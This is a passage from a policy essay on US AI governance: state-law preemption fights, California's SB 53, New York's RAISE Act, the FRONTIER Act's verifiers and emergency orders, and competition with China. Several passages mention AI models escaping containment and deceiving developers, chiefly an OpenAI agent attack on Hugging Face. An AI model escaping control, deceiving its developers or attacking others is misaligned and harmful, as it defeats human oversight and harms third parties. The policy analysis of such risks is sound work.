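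Thierer's precedents are narrower than his proposal. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, but not from regulating what companies did online. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 restrained a federal regulator, not the states, and it mainly let paying passengers accept risks to themselves. The government kept its power to protect people on the ground, who are the better comparison if the concern is a catastrophe caused by AI.

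### The ten-year clause

Thierer (2024) recommended the learning period moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024. He sent the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) said he would prefer that Congress comprehensively preempt state barriers, but he doubted that its members could agree on a federal framework, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative.

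The next month, the committee put a moratorium into the budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* supported the moratorium and quoted its central sentence. Under that sentence, no state or locality could enforce "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years, with a few exceptions.

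Thierer's filing is a documented contribution, and Lichfield credits him with first floating the idea, but neither fact shows that he drafted the clause. The clause differed from his proposal in important ways. It bound only the states, whereas he had wanted to restrain federal regulators too. It also stopped states from enforcing existing laws, while he had mostly written about new ones. Thierer's original proposal was broader than Lichfield suggests in saying that it covered only rules for developers. By April 2025 Thierer also wanted to stop laws like Colorado's, which applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

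Other groups also supported the moratorium. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) answered questions about the clause for R Street while Congress debated it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that civil rights and privacy laws would survive, and that a state could keep a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves if it applied the rule to all similar systems, whether or not they used AI. On 30 June, Bradley (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce called for a "national learning period". The wording suggests that Thierer's phrase had spread, but not that R Street was involved in the Chamber's campaign.

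A writer for AEI called the moratorium a "pragmatic compromise" that would put pressure on Congress, because members could no longer point to the states as an excuse for doing nothing. It could just as easily have reduced the pressure. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange, and a ten-year moratorium would have given them that relief without any federal rules.

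Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. A budget bill needs only a simple majority there, but its provisions must concern money, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

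The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for Blackburn's amendment once he knew he had lost, and in September he called the idea "not at all dead" (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). That same month, Thierer again urged a House committee to act promptly (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*).

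### The defence bill and the executive order

On 20 November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. They had not published the text, so outsiders could not tell whether the proposal contained any federal rules. The attempt failed within weeks.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge unlawful state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws. It also asked officials to draft legislation for Congress.

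The White House described its purpose as preventing a "patchwork", which is also R Street's preferred term for the problem. The shared term shows only that their ideas are similar. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had used it when he signed his state's law in 2024, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, traces the complaint to technology companies that opposed California's 2020 privacy law.

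A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, because only Congress can pass the statutes that override it. Butler agrees on this with Chilson, who supports preemption. Chilson said in May 2026 that the authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The Justice Department therefore has to argue that each state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

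The Justice Department made its first attempt to overturn a state AI law in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the Colorado law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department objected to an exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so even a win would have done little to settle whether states may regulate AI in general. No court ruled on the objection, because Governor Polis signed a milder replacement law on 14 May.

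Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department backed xAI again in August, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make people in photographs appear naked. xAI claimed that the ban violates freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company has appealed. Such tools can produce sexual images of children, so the case was an awkward choice for an administration that was telling conservatives it would leave child protection to the states.

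The other parts of the order moved slowly. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for identifying burdensome state laws, and in May National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* still described that work as stalled. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its law by then.

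### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026, the administration published four pages of non-binding recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under the recommendations, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", punish developers for others' illegal use of their products, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and could decide where companies build data centres.

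The framework's main themes include children, local communities, copyright and censorship. They closely match Blackburn's complaint the summer before that the moratorium would let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." WTOP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Chilson saw the framework as an attempt to "build a larger tent." Blackburn welcomed it as a roadmap. The opponents of 2025 therefore probably shaped the framework more than the think tanks that had supported the moratorium did, although the ban on regulating development is close to what Thierer had wanted.

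In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that offered more in return for preemption. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years while placing federal safety duties on the largest developers.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | New federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
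| R Street Institute, 2024 | AI rules that obstruct a national market, for a limited period | None; it would restrain federal regulators too |
| House clause, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and undue burdens on its use | Some, for example on children, but catastrophic risk is not a main theme |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically about AI development, for three years | Safety duties for the largest developers |

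### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption make roughly the same argument whichever version they prefer:

1. Companies sell the same AI models across the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state.
2. If states make different rules, companies must obey all of them, which is hardest on small firms.
3. A rule in a large state such as California can determine what people in other states may buy, although they have no vote there.
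4. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that it can prevent problems like these.
5. Therefore Congress should override state AI laws.

The first premise is mostly right about models but not about their uses. A company can turn off a hiring tool in Illinois and leave it on in Indiana. Lichfield compares laws on development to telling Ford what cars it may build, and laws on use to speed limits, which drivers can obey even though they vary by state. He found that most state AI laws deal with use.

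Thierer supports the second premise by citing the more than 900 bills that state legislators introduced in the first three months of 2025, but bills impose no obligations unless they are enacted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 bills for the whole year, of which states enacted 131. The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. The Institute for Law & AI's analyst thought in late 2025 that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on AI companies, but he accepted that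 early regulation can be hard to undo.

Matt Schruers, who leads the association, gave a better example of a real conflict at a Washington panel. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But many of these laws exist to protect children, and the White House says it wants to let states do that. Preemption might therefore not apply where the conflict is clearest.

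Thierer wrote that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have raised constitutional problems by regulating companies far beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court made that kind of legal challenge harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. Anyone who objects to California's influence therefore has good reason to turn to Congress.

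These arguments support having a single rule, but they do not show that it should be weak. A strict, uniform federal law would solve the patchwork problem just as well. To justify a moratorium on state laws without federal rules, supporters must also rely on the claims of permissionless innovation, especially that existing law is good enough.

### Conservatives against preemption

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress in June 2025 to drop the moratorium. They objected partly on principle, since conservatives have long argued that states should govern themselves where they can and that a mistake in one state does less damage than a mistake in Washington. They also had a practical reason, because Republican states had AI laws of their own that they could lose. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids anyone to develop AI that encourages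 people to kill themselves. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press that the White House framework could preempt some parts of the Texas code but not others.

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, made the federalist argument to the Washington panel, saying that states are "laboratories of democracy" and acted because Congress had not. His bill HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. It is hard to present preemption as a defence against California alone when a Republican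 White House intervened against a Republican bill in a Republican state.

Fiefia still thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while he wants states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Yet his bill dealt partly with catastrophic risks. He can defend it as a stopgap until Congress acts, but then he and Thierer disagree less about who should eventually regulate frontier models than about what should happen in the meantime.

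Social conservatives care more about protecting children than about the division of powers. Blackburn said in 2025 that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for privacy and for children online. She could therefore oppose the moratorium and then publish her own national AI bill.

The Institute for Family Studies opposed preemption for similar reasons, and it also objected to the December order on democratic grounds. Michael Toscano, who directs its work on technology, thought the administration had lost an opportunity to consult the Republican Party broadly, and that it made no sense for a populist movement to cut the people out of the most important question of the day. His complaint applies better to the order and to the attempt to slip preemption into the defence bill than to a bill that Congress debates openly.

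Many opponents also distrust the companies and doubt that exemptions for child safety would hold up in court. In June 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze in the House draft. They wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it to strike down state laws. The uncertainty over "generally applicable" laws makes this a reasonable fear. Companies with large legal budgets would benefit even from cases they eventually lost, if a state delayed enforcing its law until the case was decided.

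### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are good tests of both sides' claims because they regulate frontier model development and would be among the first laws preempted.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Critical safety incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows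 fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and copied much of California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the final law requires a published safety plan, and it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. It differs from SB 53 in requiring companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, and in setting fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

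A company can obey both the California and New York laws. If it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it can probably use nearly the same safety plan in both states. It will have to deal with two regulators and check two sets of definitions, but this is a small burden for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Start-ups below that level are exempt from most of the duties. The New York law isn't yet in force, so nobody knows how differently the two states will interpret similar wording.

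Supporters of preemption can fairly argue that two similar laws are weak evidence of what fifty states will do. Illinois now has a frontier law too, and later states may copy less. So far, though, legislators have mostly followed California. Fiefia's bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline, and the House draft borrowed California's definition of catastrophe almost exactly. This similarity weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, but it strengthens the complaint about California's influence, since the state's law has in effect become the starting point for a national rule.

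SB 53 only partly fills the gap that opponents of preemption want the states to fill. It treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. Unless the July attack on Hugging Face fell into that category, OpenAI may not have had to report it to California. Still, if Congress preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a replacement, the largest American developers would lose their main legal duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The 2025 moratorium would have had that effect, and the White House framework could too, depending on what Congress put in its national standard.

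### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. The Justice Department has merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the old one's cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force has a much wider job, which includes prosecuting people who misuse AI. The Minnesota appeal may produce a ruling, but it would probably be about free speech.

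The midterm elections have changed what a federal law would look like. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the June draft's safety rules, so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, so they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. A federal minimum standard would leave SB 53 in place wherever it was stricter, and companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

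Free-market scholars had a warning of this problem before the election, when Trump administration officials discussed in May whether the government should approve AI models as it approves drugs. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute objected in the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that the administration was abandoning its light touch after only a couple of months. The people who write a national rule decide how light it is, and if that rule is a ceiling, no state can offer companies a way out.

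## Audits, shutdown powers and limits on the executive

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary tests of new models, stopping short of the approval system his officials had discussed in May. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the administration's change of course to April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that developers and the government would together choose "trusted partners" to receive early access to the models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order's focus on testing models before release as a clear shift from the administration's earlier emphasis on deregulation and exports.

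Some scholars on the right and at the innovation groups would accept more binding rules for companies. They want outsiders to check a company's safety work, and some would let the government stop a dangerous model. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows why such a law also needs to limit the government.

### Voluntary tests and compulsory orders

The June order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the government's classified tests. But soon after Trump signed it, the department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said the directive asserted expansive authority over AI models. The government could therefore order a developer to cut off its foreign customers even if the developer had declined the voluntary tests.

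Earlier in the year the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may reasonably prefer a supplier that accepts its terms, but it could have ended the contract without calling the company a security threat. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. Noble and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a court brief against the Pentagon's actions.

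The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September adds promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, and Trump said he would name the person to oversee it.

Some members of Congress would give the executive much more power. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill requiring developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could nationalize technology it judged too dangerous, and that fewer people would try to advance AI if the government might take the result. Hawley supported the aims of Trump's June order but wanted its reporting and monitoring to be mandatory, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues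 Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

Juan Londono, the Cato scholar who had objected to the approval idea in May, warned in October that the government's existing power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and endangers free expression (Londono 2026, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*). He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

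### Private verifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes keeping the government one step removed from AI developers by having a government commission license private organizations to check them. Participation would be voluntary. A licensed verifier would audit each participating developer every year against the verifier's own published standards for safety and security. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort lawsuits (civil claims such as negligence) by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection law.

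Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern a technology that people can use for almost anything. A power company is liable if a neglected line starts a fire, but not for what a criminal does with the electricity. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved even if another was more to blame.

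The scheme relies on a chain of incentives:

1. Developers dislike unpredictable lawsuits, so they will join if the protection is worth more to them than the cost of meeting a verifier's standards.
2. Several verifiers compete for their business, which gives each of them a reason to find cheaper and better ways to test AI.
3. A verifier can also attract business by being lenient.
4. If a verifier negligently overlooks a danger, the commission can revoke its licence. All its clients then lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.
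5. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient.

The last step depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict verifier costs a company $100 million a year in fees, tests and delays, a lenient one costs $40 million, and the protection is worth $500 million. The company saves $60 million by choosing the lenient verifier, so it will choose the strict one only if the lenient one is at least 12 percentage points more likely to lose its licence that year. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so the real difference might be much smaller. If the protection were worth $5 billion, a difference of 1.2 points would be enough.

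The commission might also hesitate to close a verifier that most of the industry used. Financial auditing has had this problem. After a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, only four large audit firms remained. In 2005 prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, pay a large penalty to avoid trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three.

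Ball's offer does least to prevent the largest disasters. Shavell argued that lawsuits do little to deter harm that a company could never pay for. If he is right, a promise to remove those lawsuits is also a weak incentive. Ball would still hold developers liable for harm from their own use of their models. His example is a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people online, which closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face fifteen months later. Under his scheme, OpenAI could still have been sued over that attack, and a good verifier might have noticed the weak containment beforehand.

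### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also uses licensed private verifiers, but requires the largest companies to use them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with higher revenue and AI spending have additional duties.

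| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year |
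| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while a verifier judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. A company could therefore pass an audit by following a poor plan. The bill calls the verifiers independent verification organizations and gives them access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Each verifier must send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company cannot keep unfavorable findings from the department.

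The bill's test for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 billion. On a simple reading, a verifier could accept that risk in a model it expected to produce $200 billion of benefits. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility would find this test far too permissive for some models and impossible to calculate for others.

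The bill guards against lenient verifiers differently from Ball's scheme. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified falls below the standard, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The verifier bears most of the risk, because the company chooses its own verifier and would presumably just have to hire another. The exception encourages verifiers to report every weakness they can find, which is better than silence, although a long list of minor faults could hide a serious one. The bill itself does not oblige the company to follow the recommendations, but the department's regulations could.

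People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A careless verifier would have little to lose beyond its licence and reputation.

A new under secretary, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would issue and revoke these licences and write many of the detailed rules. Ball wanted a commission with some members chosen by Congress and no broad rulemaking power, partly to prevent political interference. His design would give a president hostile to an AI company fewer ways to punish it.

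### Reactions to the bill

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date for governing the risks of frontier AI. The view is his own, not FAI's. He likes the bill because it leaves technical standards to the verifiers and doesn't write today's methods into law. He also prefers its preemption, which is narrower than the June draft's, and thinks it sensible to keep the most intensive checks for the largest companies.

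King objects that a developer counts as very large only if it has both high revenue and high spending. A research company could therefore spend more than $10 billion, have no revenue and avoid the licensed verifiers. It would also avoid the annual audit, because the bill's definition of a large developer requires revenue too. King would let either revenue or spending qualify a company as very large. He also objects that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better methods could soon produce equally dangerous models with less computing power.

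Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI verification, also welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said it would create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. Fathom's praise is weak evidence of wide support, since Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. Better evidence comes from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who, King reports, had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

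Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that any federal framework must preempt state law to do good, though it was discussing a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell rather than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Trahan's planned rewrite of the bill would leave stricter state laws in force, so it seems not to meet Cato's condition.

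### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power may have a better chance of becoming law than the rest of the bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that very large majorities in Congress might support "kill switches" for AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Trump has also spoken in favour of them, though he warns against burdensome regulation.

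The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. If there is no time to warn the company, the order can take effect without notice. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as often as the facts at the time justify. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

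The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken for that reason.

This clause would probably not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon. It applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason, and the Pentagon was acting on a dispute over contract terms. The Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals is a closer case, but the department could say it was protecting sensitive technology rather than preventing a catastrophe. An administration could avoid the bill's procedures simply by giving a different reason.

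### Cato's threshold and the moving frontier

Ten days after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an AI safety law should restrain the executive as well as the companies. He called for a clear threshold of catastrophic risk, review by a judge and protection for speech. He thinks the threat of Trump's veto gives the new Congress an opportunity to pass light rules that address the main concerns.

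A clear threshold restrains officials because it lets a company, and later a judge, see whether the government had grounds to act. But the Center for Data Innovation makes a good case against the clearest threshold in current law, the number of computing operations. In the center's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes that no model on the market had used 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's 2023 order adopted that figure. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far from the frontier by then. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, to get much of the same ability with a fraction of the computing power.

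Maldonado wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to define which models are subject to special rules, based on dangerous capabilities, and to update the definition regularly. This need not conflict with Cato's proposal, because Congress could keep the definition flexible while setting a strict threshold of catastrophic risk for government intervention.

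CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so some tension remains. Officials who can redefine the frontier can also bring a company they dislike under the rules. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by letting officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, a restriction King wants to change. Ball would regulate frontier companies, including all their models and research practices, instead of individual models. That would avoid much of the trouble with distillation, though Congress would still have to decide which companies qualify.

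### A model that has killed nobody

A hypothetical case shows how the thresholds differ. Suppose a very large developer distils a small model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. In a private test, the model gives a chemist working instructions, unavailable anywhere else, for a weapon that could kill thousands. The developer has not released the model, and nobody has been hurt.

The small model is below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, so the Secretary probably could not suspend it. An order against the larger model would cover the small one only if the Secretary had issued the order before the developer made the small model. Maldonado's definition would cover the small model, but only after someone had tested it. A law that applies only to dangerous models can't easily require the tests that show which models are dangerous. Congress could solve this by requiring every company that spends above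 a certain amount to test all its models, with stricter rules for those that show dangerous capabilities.

If the same model had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the bill would treat it as a catastrophic risk even though nobody had died. The definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers risks from developing or storing a model. The company would not have to report the test as a safety incident, because nothing had gone wrong. But if its verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

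The bill is much less clear about when a risk becomes imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a model locked in a company's servers arguably presents a foreseeable risk already. One Secretary could order the company to stop all work on the model while another saw no emergency. The bill requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has published assessment methods, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

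Londono is right to demand a clear threshold, but it should not depend on actual deaths, because the government could then act only after a catastrophe. A better threshold would specify the dangerous capability, the test that demonstrates it and the safeguards that would let the company keep the model.

The bill is clearer about loss of control. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it injured no one. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of concluding that its agents were responsible, whereas California's SB 53 may not have required a report.

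### Judges and speech

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company might have to wait about six weeks to challenge the order. If the Secretary let it expire without issuing a final order, it seems no court could ever decide whether it had been lawful. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C. could overturn a final order only if it found the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that test usually defer to officials on technical questions.

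It makes sense to let the government act before a judge has heard the case, because an escaping model could do enormous damage in a day, but that doesn't justify a six-week wait. When a federal court issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days. Congress could set the same limit here and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension. Judges who are not experts on AI could rely on expert witnesses, as they regularly do in cases about drugs and aircraft.

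Protection for speech may be the hardest of Cato's demands to write into a safety law. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), who works for the technology think tank TechFreedom, argues that what a language model writes is speech, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may say. An official with power to suspend dangerous models might be tempted to call a model dangerous because of its politics. The FRONTIER Act makes this less likely because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form.

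Companies can use the same constitutional protection against safety laws. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the company considers this requirement compelled speech and wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. A lower court applied a milder test and refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act's public safety reports would be open to the same challenge. Congress could protect what models write and still require companies to disclose facts about safety, but the courts would decide whether that requirement was constitutional.

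## Competition with China

The audits and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would fall mainly on American companies. A Chinese developer with no business in the United States could ignore them. Many think tank writers object to AI regulation in general for this reason, and their race argument goes roughly like this:

1. The country with the most advanced AI will gain a decisive economic or military advantage.
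2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows American companies by more than the protection it gives is worth.
4. China would not slow down if the United States did.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow its AI companies with regulation.

The argument depends on all four premises. If China were ten years behind, for example, the United States could spend a year on safety tests and still be far ahead.

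### The evidence for each premise

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the side with the better AI model to hold "a decisive advantage" in future wars. He cites American operations in Iran, in which, according to a senior commander, AI cut the time needed to identify targets from hours or days to seconds. At Heritage, Swanson and Richards call AI and robots central to the coming economic, cyber and military competitions. The White House's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and its lead author, Dean Ball, later joined FAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Trump had drafted an order for "Manhattan Projects" in military AI and a review of burdensome rules. The newspaper linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, which said the draft was not an official position.

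AI helps an army find targets faster, but this doesn't show that an army with a slightly better model would defeat an enemy with more missiles and drones. A small lead would matter far more if AI could automate AI research, as Ball expects, because the leader might then pull further ahead every month. The economic case for a small lead is weaker if ITIF is right that growth depends on how widely businesses adopt a technology, because a country with the second-best models could gain more than its rival by using them more.

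The claim that China is close behind has better support. Swanson wrote in July that China was "no longer nine months behind" and had nearly caught up. He based this on two new models, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, but gave no measurements. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in late September with a score of 58. SiliconANGLE reported that month that the Chinese company Xiaomi put its own new model at 46.3 and Kimi K3 at 44. Both are open-weight models, and a Chinese company may have a better unreleased one. Still, these figures suggest that China is months rather than years behind, and that a sizable gap remained in September.

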